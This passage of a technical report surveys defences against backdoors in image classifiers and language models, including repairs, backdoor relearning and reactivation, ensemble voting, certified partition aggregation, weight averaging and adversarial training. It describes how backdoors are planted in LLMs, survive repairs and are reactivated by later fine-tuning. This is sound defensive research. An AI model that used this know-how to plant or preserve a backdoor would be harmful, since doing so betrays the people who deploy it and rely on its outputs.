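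Shared data is harder to rule out. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) reused text from Gaperon, a family of language models whose makers had poisoned the training data for research. The poisoned text taught Gaperon to switch to French or German after a trigger. Bouger and colleagues changed the triggers and added the text to further training of Qwen and Llama models, which learned the same behaviour. Two unrelated laboratories that collect the same poisoned web pages could therefore train the same backdoor into their models. The experiment does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers put each backdoor into 1% of the training examples.

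Two models from one publisher also share its staff, its security and its signing key. A dishonest employee could have tampered with both.

The manufacturer should therefore choose a replacement that avoids the routes contributing most to *p*. For the community fine-tune, those are its maker and the pictures its maker used, so moving to the signed release helps a good deal if no scan has raised an alarm. If a scan has raised one, a model from a different laboratory is better, provided it performs well enough on the task.

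### Repairing an image classifier

The manufacturer could repair the teacher before distillation or the student afterwards. Repairing the student also addresses backdoors that came from poisoned distillation images or lay dormant in the teacher.

Fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The team continues training the suspect model on clean, correctly labelled photographs, and the changes to the weights may overwrite the backdoor. But clean photographs contain no trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the model for responding to one. A backdoor that uses weights the clean task hardly needs can survive almost unchanged.

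Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, removes little-used parts of the network. The defending team runs clean photographs through the model and records how active each unit in a late layer is. It then removes units one by one, least active first, until accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Huo and Wolter stopped after a drop of five percentage points. A short round of fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The method assumes that units that stay inactive on clean inputs are part of the backdoor, so it fails when the backdoor relies on units that ordinary images also activate.

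Neural attention distillation uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as a guide. Although it is a form of distillation, it changes the suspect model's own weights:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs.
2. For each chosen layer, square the activations and add them up across channels. This gives a map *A* of the regions in the photograph to which the layer responds most.
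3. Train the suspect model on the clean photographs to give the right class and to match the copy's maps.

The loss in the last step is

$$L=H(y,s)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A_l^{\text{copy}}}{\|A_l^{\text{copy}}\|_2}-\frac{A_l^{\text{suspect}}}{\|A_l^{\text{suspect}}\|_2}\right\|_2,$$

where *y* is the true label, *s* the suspect model's probabilities, *l* the layer and β the weight given to the maps. If fine-tuning has weakened the copy's response to the trigger, the suspect model should learn the weaker response. If the backdoor came through the fine-tuning intact, the guide is little better than the original.

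Adversarial neuron pruning identifies backdoor neurons by how sensitive they are. Wu and Wang, who published it in 2021, observed that small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored model's neurons make it misclassify clean images as the attacker's class more easily than a clean model would. The method gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which scales its weights *w*, and solves

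$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^N}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big].$$

*L* is the loss on clean photographs. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second makes it accurate even after the most harmful change δ of size ε or less. The full method treats the neurons' bias terms similarly. Neurons that make the model fragile get low mask values, and the team removes neurons whose values fall below a threshold.

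I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), searches for harmful changes to the image instead. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(y_i,\,T_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

I-BAU's inner step searches for a single change δ, no larger than *C*, that makes the teacher *T* misclassify as many clean photographs as possible. Its outer step adjusts the weights θ until the teacher classifies the photographs correctly despite the change. As in the second part of ABD, the defence for data-free distillation, δ may come to resemble the trigger, but unlike ABD, I-BAU needs labelled photographs. When I-BAU computes the direction of each weight update, it accounts for how the best δ depends on the weights.

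Huo and Wolter gave each repair they tested about 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of the training set. Wu and Wang reported good results for neuron pruning with 1%, and Zeng and colleagues reported that I-BAU still worked with 100 images. The manufacturer's small trusted dataset may therefore be enough for a repair.

None of the older repairs in Huo and Wolter's comparison worked against all six backdoors. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation, neuron pruning and FT-SAM (a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights) each left at least one backdoor with an attack success rate above 40% on CIFAR-10. Neuron pruning cut the success rate of the correct-label attack described above to 4.6%, whereas FT-SAM left it at 81%. For another attack that keeps the labels correct, the rate was 54% after neuron pruning and 9% after FT-SAM. A team that doesn't know which backdoor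 it faces therefore can't use these results to choose a repair.

### Repairing a language model

Repairs for language models have to deal with a much larger set of possible triggers, but several recent ones don't try to identify the attacker's. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activations:

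$$\Delta_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_l(x_i\text{ with trigger})-h_l(x_i)\big),$$

where *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For different types, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

This suggested that removing one backdoor might weaken another with the same purpose. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with 200 harmful requests containing a trigger the defender chose, then fine-tunes it to refuse 200 requests containing that trigger. The attacker's trigger appears in neither round, but attack success fell sharply for all nine combinations of model and backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on refusals with the Llama model. Attack success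 remained at 24% to 88%, so extra training in refusing does not explain the result.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, change the weights more selectively:

1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless.
2. Keep the string if it makes the model comply often enough.
3. Compare each neuron's average activation with and without the string.
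4. Multiply the weights of the neurons that differ most by a small factor, which largely silences them.

The last step affected about 0.1% of the neurons. The table compares the two repairs. The dummy backdoor figures are averages over three backdoors, and ability is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks marked by another language model. The neuron pruning figures are averages over four backdoors, and the range after repair covers tests with the strings the search found and with the attacker's original triggers.

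| Repair | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 3.4% | 5.18 before, 5.35 after |
| Dummy backdoor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.5% | 1.7% | 5.14 before, 5.21 after |
| Dummy backdoor | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 0.3% | 4.60 before, 4.08 after |
| Neuron pruning | Llama-2-7B-chat | 82.4% | 9.4–10.5% | About 97% kept, averaged over models and tests |
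| Neuron pruning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 0.2–0.3% | As above |
| Neuron pruning | Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.0% | 0.3–4.4% | As above |
| Neuron pruning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 0.4–1.5% | As above |
| Neuron pruning | Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.0–0.2% | As above |

The Mistral model lost about 11% of its score, although Iwahana and colleagues describe the loss of ability as insubstantial. Their method also requires the defender to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who might train a backdoor to change the activations in an unusual direction.

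The pruning results have a different weakness. Li and colleagues kept a string only if its success rate was at least 90% of the original trigger's, which a real defender would not know. The strings also looked like gibberish and were largely unrelated to the planted triggers. Some may be adversarial inputs that would also work on a clean model, although pruning the neurons they activated did disable the real triggers.

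Bouger and colleagues tested how much removing one backdoor affects others with different purposes. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then removed one at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the text to German also removed the one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Removing one that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" had almost no effect on the French one. The two backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the other kinds. Training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors.

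Removing one backdoor also removed a second when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly would have. The second backdoor's attack success barely changed until this similarity passed a threshold, then dropped sharply. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's backdoor cannot measure the similarity. The form of the trigger may also matter. Nearly all the triggers were three unusual words, and when the researchers replaced one with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the backdoor with the emoji trigger.

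The removal step reduced ability only slightly, with scores on three standard tests within about a point of those of models trained on clean text. But a defender using this method must first plant a backdoor to remove. Planting the eight backdoors in Qwen3-8B lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7 to 70.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra training on web text and not to the backdoors, but the defender would end up with a weaker model either way.

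Other repairs use clean models. *Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect one to dilute the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what a backdoor looks like in the weights, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match. Like a weight scan, this second method needs examples that resemble the attacker's backdoor.

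### Whether the repair lasts

A low attack success rate straight after a repair can be misleading. Min and colleagues repaired backdoored image classifiers with five methods, including neuron pruning and I-BAU, and then trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. There were fewer than 25 triggered images in the tests where 5% of the original CIFAR-10 training images had been poisoned.

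All five kinds of repaired model quickly relearned the backdoor. Attack success recovered by about 82 percentage points on average after neuron pruning, and by about 85 after a fine-tuning method called FST. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same images, and neither did models repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. In one set of tests, average attack success in the latter rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The other repairs had evidently left much of the backdoor in place.

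Min and colleagues looked for the reason by mixing the backdoored weights with the repaired ones:

$$W(s)=(1-s)\,W_{\text{backdoored}}+s\,W_{\text{repaired}}.$$

They varied *s* from 1 down to 0 and measured attack success. For models given the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For models repaired with the real trigger, it stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had moved the weights only a short distance from those of the backdoored model, so a little further training could move them back.

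Their own repair, path-aware minimisation, tries to move the model further. It reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to correctly labelled photographs, and at each step computes the update for a model slightly closer to the backdoored one:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_{\text{backdoored}}-W}{\|W_{\text{backdoored}}-W\|_2}\right),$$

where η is the size of the update and ρ is how far back the method looks. After the same retraining, average attack success was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, where one backdoor returned to 14%. The repair cost about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

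An attacker may not need to influence later training to reactivate a backdoor after a repair. Min and colleagues found that small additional changes to triggered images raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average. The same changes had little effect on clean models. When the attacker had prepared for a different repair, attack success averaged 32%. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports traces of backdoors in repaired image models, though its attack was less effective against defenders who add noise to each input.

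Ordinary further training can activate some backdoors. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that does not respond to its trigger until the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. *Watch your steps* (2025) reports language models that behave well until the user fine-tunes or distils them. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind relied on restrictive assumptions, such as part of the model staying frozen, but the attack it presents targets image models whose users retrain every layer. Fine-tuning a model to repair it could therefore activate a backdoor of this kind.

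The manufacturer will probably retrain its student whenever it introduces a new part. A repaired backdoor could return if somebody slipped a few triggered photographs into the new data, and a dormant backdoor could become active even without them. The manufacturer therefore needs to control later training data as strictly as the first batch and repeat its tests each time it retrains.

### When to call a model repaired

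The obvious measure of a repair is the attack success rate, which the manufacturer cannot compute without the trigger. Khilar points out that finding a trigger by testing means guessing it. Testing the model on a trigger recovered by a scan gives only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the scan may have recovered only part of the real trigger. In Min and colleagues' tests, the backdoor came back after some repairs, including one that had used reconstructed triggers.

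Better evidence comes from planting known backdoors in copies of the suspect teacher and checking whether the repair removes them:

1. Plant a different backdoor in each copy, using triggers that could plausibly reach the camera, such as stickers, dabs of paint and faint patterns. Include some attacks that leave the labels correct.
2. Have somebody who doesn't know the triggers repair every copy with the same settings. This prevents the kind of tuning that relies on knowing the trigger.
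3. Measure attack success and clean accuracy.
4. Retrain each copy briefly on photographs that include a few triggered ones, and do the same with a model that never had the backdoor. If the repaired copy learns the trigger faster, the repair has left something behind.
5. Repeat the measurements after distillation and after ordinary training on new photographs. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a similar sequence for language models, with clean data for the original task followed by unrelated programming and mathematics tasks.

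If the repair removes every planted backdoor, the 95% bound used earlier for false alarms also applies to the repair's failure rate. Ten successes give a bound of 26%, and 29 lower it to 10%. The bound covers only backdoors like the ones in the test, and a freshly planted backdoor may be easier to remove than one the model learned during its original training.

The test gives little evidence about an attacker who expected the repair. Suppose the manufacturer gets 29 successes, so that at most 10% of ordinary backdoors survive, but half the likely attackers designed theirs to survive the repair completely. The repair then leaves up to 55% of the risk. For the community fine-tune, *pt* would fall from 0.37% to about 0.20%. If no scan had raised an alarm, switching to the signed release would reduce it to about 0.07% without any repair.

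## Do several models together protect better than one?

The manufacturer still relies on a single model after replacing, retraining or repairing the teacher. It could instead combine several, so that a backdoor in one has less influence. The models can vote on each photograph, and they can come from separate suppliers or be trained on separate parts of one dataset. The manufacturer can also merge several models into one before deployment, by distilling one student from several teachers or by averaging the models' weights. A backdoor that all the models share can defeat any of these designs.

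### Voting among models from separate suppliers

To set up a vote, the manufacturer would distil one student from each of three teachers and run all three students on every photograph. Each student predicts a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the final answer. If all three disagree, an inspector can look at the part. If one student has a backdoor and a photograph contains its trigger, the other two can still outvote that student.

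Suppose each student has a 5% chance of carrying a working backdoor. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least two students have one is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.7\%.$$

The result is much worse if the teachers are related. Suppose three of the five percentage points come from a laboratory release from which all three teachers descend. Let *s* be the 3% chance of a backdoor from that ancestor, and *r* the chance of one from each student's own routes. For the total to stay at 5%, *r* must be about 2.1%. The probability of a backdoored majority is then

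$$s+(1-s)\big[3r^2(1-r)+r^3\big]\approx 3.1\%.$$

Adding students does little to reduce the shared part. Going from three students to five lowers the independent figure from 0.7% to 0.12%, but lowers the figure that includes the shared part only from 3.1% to 3.0%. The manufacturer gains more by checking that the teachers have separate histories than by adding a fourth or fifth.

Both figures are upper bounds on the chance that backdoors alone can decide the vote, because two backdoored students must also respond to the same trigger with the same wrong answer. Unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, so a sticker that activates one student's backdoor would leave the other voting normally. The 0.7% is therefore probably much too high. The 3.1% may be close to the truth, because nearly all of it comes from a backdoored ancestor, and every student that inherited the backdoor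 would respond to the same trigger.

In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) trained seven image classifiers, each with a backdoor that had its own trigger, and tested a majority vote among them. All seven backdoors aimed at the same class, which is realistic for a factory, where anyone attacking the inspection would want the answer "sound". Each trigger worked on its own model at least 99.9% of the time on handwritten digits and 76% to 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. Against the majority vote, average attack success was 5.6% on the digits and 5.1% on CIFAR-10.

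Those rates are low but still higher than for a clean model, which gave the attacker's class on 0.0% and 2.9% of the same images. Some models had evidently learned to respond to triggers planted in other models. Heydari and colleagues deliberately made three of the CIFAR-10 triggers similar, but they did not do this for the digits, and the vote there still failed about one time in eighteen.

How the models' votes are combined also matters. A soft vote averages their probabilities, so one very confident model can outweigh two less confident ones. If two clean students give a cracked part a 0.4 chance of being sound and a backdoored one gives it 0.99, the average is about 0.6 and the part passes. A majority vote would reject it by two to one. In tests by Heydari and colleagues, soft voting left attack success at 17.2% on digits and 12.0% on CIFAR-10.

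A single backdoored student can also do some harm, because a cracked part with the trigger passes whenever either of the two clean students misses the crack. If each clean student independently misses 5% of cracked parts, 9.75% of cracked parts with the trigger will pass, just under the manufacturer's 10% threshold for a working backdoor. The chance that at least one of the three students has a backdoor is about 14% if the students are independent, so a single backdoored student is much more likely than a backdoored majority.

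The manufacturer could guard against this by passing a part only when all three students classify it as sound. One backdoored student could then get a cracked part passed only when both others missed the crack, which would happen 0.25% of the time under the same assumptions. This rule would also reject more sound parts. If each student wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts and their mistakes are independent, the factory would scrap or recheck 5.9% of them.

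### Voting among models trained on separate data

A team that trains afresh has no teacher to worry about, but somebody may have poisoned its photographs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a vote for this problem that comes with a guarantee, called a certificate, for each answer:

1. Apply a fixed rule, called a hash function, that turns each training example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
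2. Use that number to assign the example to one of *k* parts of the dataset.
3. Train one classifier on each part, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
4. Let the *k* classifiers vote, and settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list.

An attacker who adds a poisoned photograph changes only one part, because the rule assigns each photograph to a part based on that photograph alone. The other *k* − 1 classifiers stay the same, so at most one vote changes. Removing a photograph also changes at most one vote. Altering one counts as a removal and an addition, so it can change two.

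Each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If *n*ᵢ is the number of votes for class *i* and *c* is the winner, the answer for photograph *x* is safe against up to

$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{i\neq c}\big(n_i+\mathbb{1}[i<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term 𝟙[*i* < *c*] is 1 if class *i* would win a tie against *c* and 0 otherwise, and the brackets round down.

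Suppose the manufacturer trains 50 classifiers and lists the classes in the order "sound", "scratched", "cracked". For one photograph, 30 classifiers vote for "cracked", 14 for "sound" and 6 for "scratched". "Sound" would win a tie because it comes first, so the formula gives (30 − 15)/2 = 7.5, which rounds down to 7. Seven poisoned photographs could at worst change the vote to 23 for "cracked" and 21 for "sound". An eighth could tie the vote at 22 each, and the part would pass as sound.

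Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections. The table's last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer.

| Collection | Training images | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
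| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More classifiers allow a bigger lead in the vote, but each one trains on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, using even 50 classifiers lowers accuracy a lot, and the guarantee holds for half the answers against only nine changes to the training set. The correct-label attack that Huo and Wolter tested altered 361 images, and Ma and colleagues poisoned 500 in their smaller test. The guarantee does not cover attacks of that size, though the vote may well resist more poison than it guarantees.

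The published figures are also for ordinary test images. The models' vote may be closer on a photograph with a sticker in it. The manufacturer can compute the certificate for each new photograph from the production line and send it to an inspector if the winning label has a narrow lead.

The guarantee is much stronger if the manufacturer trusts its photographs and doubts only the labels, for example because a contractor supplied the labels. All the classifiers can then share visual features learned from the whole collection without labels, and each needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the guarantee held for half the test images with up to 392 wrong labels.

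*Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* tries to improve on this method by splitting the data into smaller pieces and combining copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if its conjecture is right and their classifiers need as few training examples as possible.

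The most relevant recent improvement concerns wrong labels. The original certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a classifier's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels each classifier can withstand, then finds the fewest that could change enough votes to alter the result. Suppose ten classifiers vote eight to two and the leading class would win a tie. An attacker must change four votes, so the original certificate tolerates three wrong labels. If changing any one vote takes at least 20 wrong labels, the new certificate tolerates at least 79.

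On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers with the new certificate tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels in the median than 1,000 classifiers with the original one. A team may therefore not need to split its data into so many parts. The main results apply to idealised, infinitely wide networks and only to wrong labels, so they give the manufacturer no guarantee against altered photographs.

These certificates cover only changes to the training data and hold only if everything else the classifiers share is trustworthy, so they don't protect against a poisoned teacher. A manufacturer with few photographs would be tempted to start all 50 classifiers from the same downloaded model, because each would then need fewer examples to become accurate. A backdoor in that model could reach all 50 classifiers, and they could vote unanimously for the attacker's answer, which would then receive the largest certificate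 the formula allows.

### Distilling one student from several teachers

Heydari and colleagues proposed a way to get some of the benefit of a vote without running every model after deployment:

1. Show each photograph in a small clean dataset to all the teachers and average their logits.
2. Train an intermediate model on the same photographs to match both the averaged logits and the true labels.
3. Train a smaller student to match the intermediate model and the true labels in the same way.

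The second step is ordinary distillation, with the teachers' average logits in place of a single teacher's.

Averaging the teachers' logits dilutes the traces that a backdoor leaves in one teacher's ordinary answers. In the earlier example, the backdoor shifted the logits for a cracked part by about 1.1. If only one of three teachers has that backdoor, the average shifts by about 0.37. A teacher with unusually large logits would still influence the average more than the others, so the manufacturer should compare the size of the teachers' logits before averaging them.

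With the same seven backdoored teachers as in the voting test, the method worked very well on handwritten digits. The student's attack success rate was 0.1% and its accuracy 98.9%, half a point below a clean model's. The CIFAR-10 results were much less attractive:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Soft vote of seven teachers | 83.9% | 12.0% |
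| Majority vote of seven teachers | 83.1% | 5.1% |
| Intermediate model | 68.6% | 2.6% |
| Final student | 66.8% | 5.4% |

The final student was no safer than the majority vote and 16 points less accurate. Heydari and colleagues blame the difficulty of CIFAR-10 and the small clean dataset, which had about 4,000 images. The manufacturer could do better because it has plenty of unlabelled photographs, and matching averaged logits needs no labels.

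It is hard to tell how much of the protection came from having several teachers, because the published comparison doesn't include a student distilled from only one of them on the same clean images. In tests by Hong and colleagues, distilling from a single backdoored teacher on 10,000 clean images already kept attack success at or below 17.8%. The seven attackers also used simple triggers and had not prepared for distillation. Averaging should help most against attackers who have prepared for it, because their attacks rely on shifting the teacher's answers to clean images and averaging weakens that shift, but this test doesn't show by how much.

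### Averaging the weights of several models

Weight averaging combines models without any training. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed it as a defence against backdoors:

1. Collect several models with the same architecture that perform the same task, usually fine-tuned versions of one base model.
2. For each weight, take the average of its values across the models.
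3. Deploy the single model that results.

If *W*₀ stands for the base model's weights and Δᵢ for the changes that fine-tuning made in model *i*, the average of *n* models is

$$W'=W_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

All the models learned the task, so that skill appears in every Δᵢ and survives the averaging. Averaging cuts the strength of a backdoor in only one Δᵢ to 1/*n*, but it leaves a backdoor in *W*₀ at full strength, however many models the team adds. Weight averaging therefore depends on the models sharing the same starting weights, *W*₀, which also makes a vote among them less safe.

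In their main test, Arora and colleagues averaged six versions of the language model BERT, five with different backdoors and one clean. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after averaging | Clean model | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4%, 92.9% |
| Offensive language | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5%, 84.5% |
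| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4%, 94.5% |
| Matching questions to answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5%, 88.9% |

Some of the triggers rewrite a sentence so heavily that they mislead clean models too, so the rates in the fourth column are high. Compared with those rates, averaging removed most of the effect of every set of backdoors and hardly changed accuracy.

Averaging works less well with fewer models. When Arora and colleagues averaged one backdoored sentiment model with one clean model, attack success was between 35% and 66%. When the clean model was trained on a different collection of reviews, one trigger still worked 99.5% of the time, though averaging with three such models reduced this to 13.1%. Longer training also helped the attacker. A backdoored model trained for nine passes over the data still had an attack success rate of 67.3% after averaging with a clean model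 trained for three.

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in averaging image classifiers. After two backdoored CIFAR-10 models were averaged, a trigger based on a physical object still worked 39.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a clean model. The paper adds that when several models share a backdoor, averaging protects only as well as it would with fewer models.

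Their alternative, module switching, builds the new model by taking each component whole from one of the original models, in a pattern meant to disrupt a backdoor's path through the network. It reduced attack success for the physical trigger to 18.4%. Combining a clean sentiment model with a backdoored one left attack success at 39.3% with averaging and 12.2% with module switching.

The estimate of *p* for the manufacturer's third candidate, the merge of two community fine-tunes, is based on the assumption that a backdoor in either fine-tune would still work after merging. This assumption seems only slightly pessimistic, because most of the two-model results above exceed the 10% threshold.

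Attackers can also prepare for averaging. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones. A plain patch trigger then succeeded only 0.2% and 0.3% of the time on two datasets. Triggers that exploit weaknesses in the shared base model succeeded 27% and 84% of the time, and a strengthened version reached 97% and nearly 100%.

Triggers of this kind still worked when Pawlak and colleagues averaged only clean models, so they are partly adversarial examples, and removing the backdoored model would not fully stop them. Pawlak and colleagues' own defence, which subtracts the weight changes associated with a known, simple backdoor, lowered the 84% only to about 66%.

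Merging more models may help against some attackers who have prepared for merging. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 91.67% with two merged models to 0% with seven. But a team would have to find seven suitable versions of one base model, and trust that base model.

### Running costs

A vote multiplies the computation for each photograph by the number of models voting. A distilled or averaged model needs only one run per photograph, because the models are combined before deployment.

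| Design | Models run per photograph | Work before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among students of three teachers | 3 | Three distillations |
| Vote among classifiers trained on 50 parts of the data | 50 | 50 short training runs, about 75 minutes in total on one GPU for CIFAR-10 |
| One student from seven teachers | 1 | Running all seven teachers on the distillation photographs, then training two models |
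| Weight averaging | 1 | About 10 seconds for two models in the tests by Li and colleagues |

Module switching took 16 seconds per merge, after a 2.6-hour search that a team needs to do only once for each model design. Memory use also differs, since the seven teachers used by Heydari and colleagues had 57.4 million parameters in total, about twenty times the final student's 2.8 million.

A small computer beside the line could probably run three students but not 50. The manufacturer can reduce the computation for a three-way majority vote by running the third student only when the first two disagree. If they disagree on one photograph in ten, the average is 2.1 runs per photograph. An inspector can also look at the parts on which the students disagree, and may notice a recurring sticker. A distilled or averaged model gives only one answer, so there are no disagreements to inspect.

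## How does protection against adversarial examples change the choice?

Every ordinary classifier is exposed to adversarial examples, whatever teacher it learned from, so there is no prior *p* to estimate. The risk depends on who can submit inputs to the model, how often they would try to fool it, and how much harm one error would do.

### Who can reach the model

If attackers make *n* attempts a year, a share *s* of them succeed and each success costs *c*, the expected yearly loss is *nsc*.

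Only someone who handles a part before inspection can change what the factory camera sees. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a subcontractor tries to get bad parts past the camera by marking them, that he would mark 200, and that half would get through. The expected number of bad parts that get through is then 0.02 × 200 × 0.5, or two a year.

A website that uses a classifier to screen pictures from the public is much more exposed. Suppose it receives 50,000 uploads a day, one in 1,000 is an attack, and 60% of attacks succeed. Attacks would then cause about 11,000 errors a year. Each would probably do less harm than a missed crack, because the website can take down an unwanted picture, whereas a cracked part can injure somebody.

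The website also gives attackers an answer to every upload, so they can keep changing a picture until it passes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that a service can limit the number of attempts by looking for such repeated uploads. It also shows that attackers who know the defence can get past leading add-ons that adjust a model's outputs.

A subcontractor learns only which parts the manufacturer returns. But if he knows which teacher model the manufacturer used, he can download it and search for a pattern that misleads it. Such patterns often mislead other models too, as Wang and Zhao found with one optimised trigger.

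### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on. For a student *S* with weights θ, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} H\big(y_i,\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

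The inner maximum is the most harmful change δᵢ to photograph *x*ᵢ that alters no pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the student still gives the true label *y*ᵢ. I-BAU, the backdoor repair described earlier, has a similar objective but looks for a single change that works on many photographs.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a short attack on each batch of photographs:

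1. Start from the photographs, usually with a little random noise.
2. Run them through the student and back to find how each pixel affects the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass.
3. Move every pixel value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat the last three steps until there have been *K* rounds.
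6. Run the altered photographs through the student once more, forward and back, and update the weights.

The third and fourth steps together are

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x H\big(y,S_\theta(x^{(t)})\big)\Big),$$

where Π applies the limit. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per update, while this needs *K* for the attack and one for the weights. As *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) calculates, each update therefore costs *K* + 1 times as much, so a ten-step attack makes it eleven times as expensive. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the factor at *K* because it counts only the attack steps.

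The total can be higher if the model also needs more updates. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), adversarial training until the model stops improving can take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training. On the old graphics card used for the earlier estimate, the factor of eleven alone would lengthen training from three and a half days to more than five weeks.

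Versions of adversarial training that need less compute give up some protection. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the altered image. It repeats each batch several times but makes proportionally fewer passes over the data, so total compute hardly rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on a small CIFAR-10 network, a method called ZeroGrad left 43.5% of images correctly classified under attack, against 47.0% for ten-step training, which needs more compute.

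### How much protection it gives

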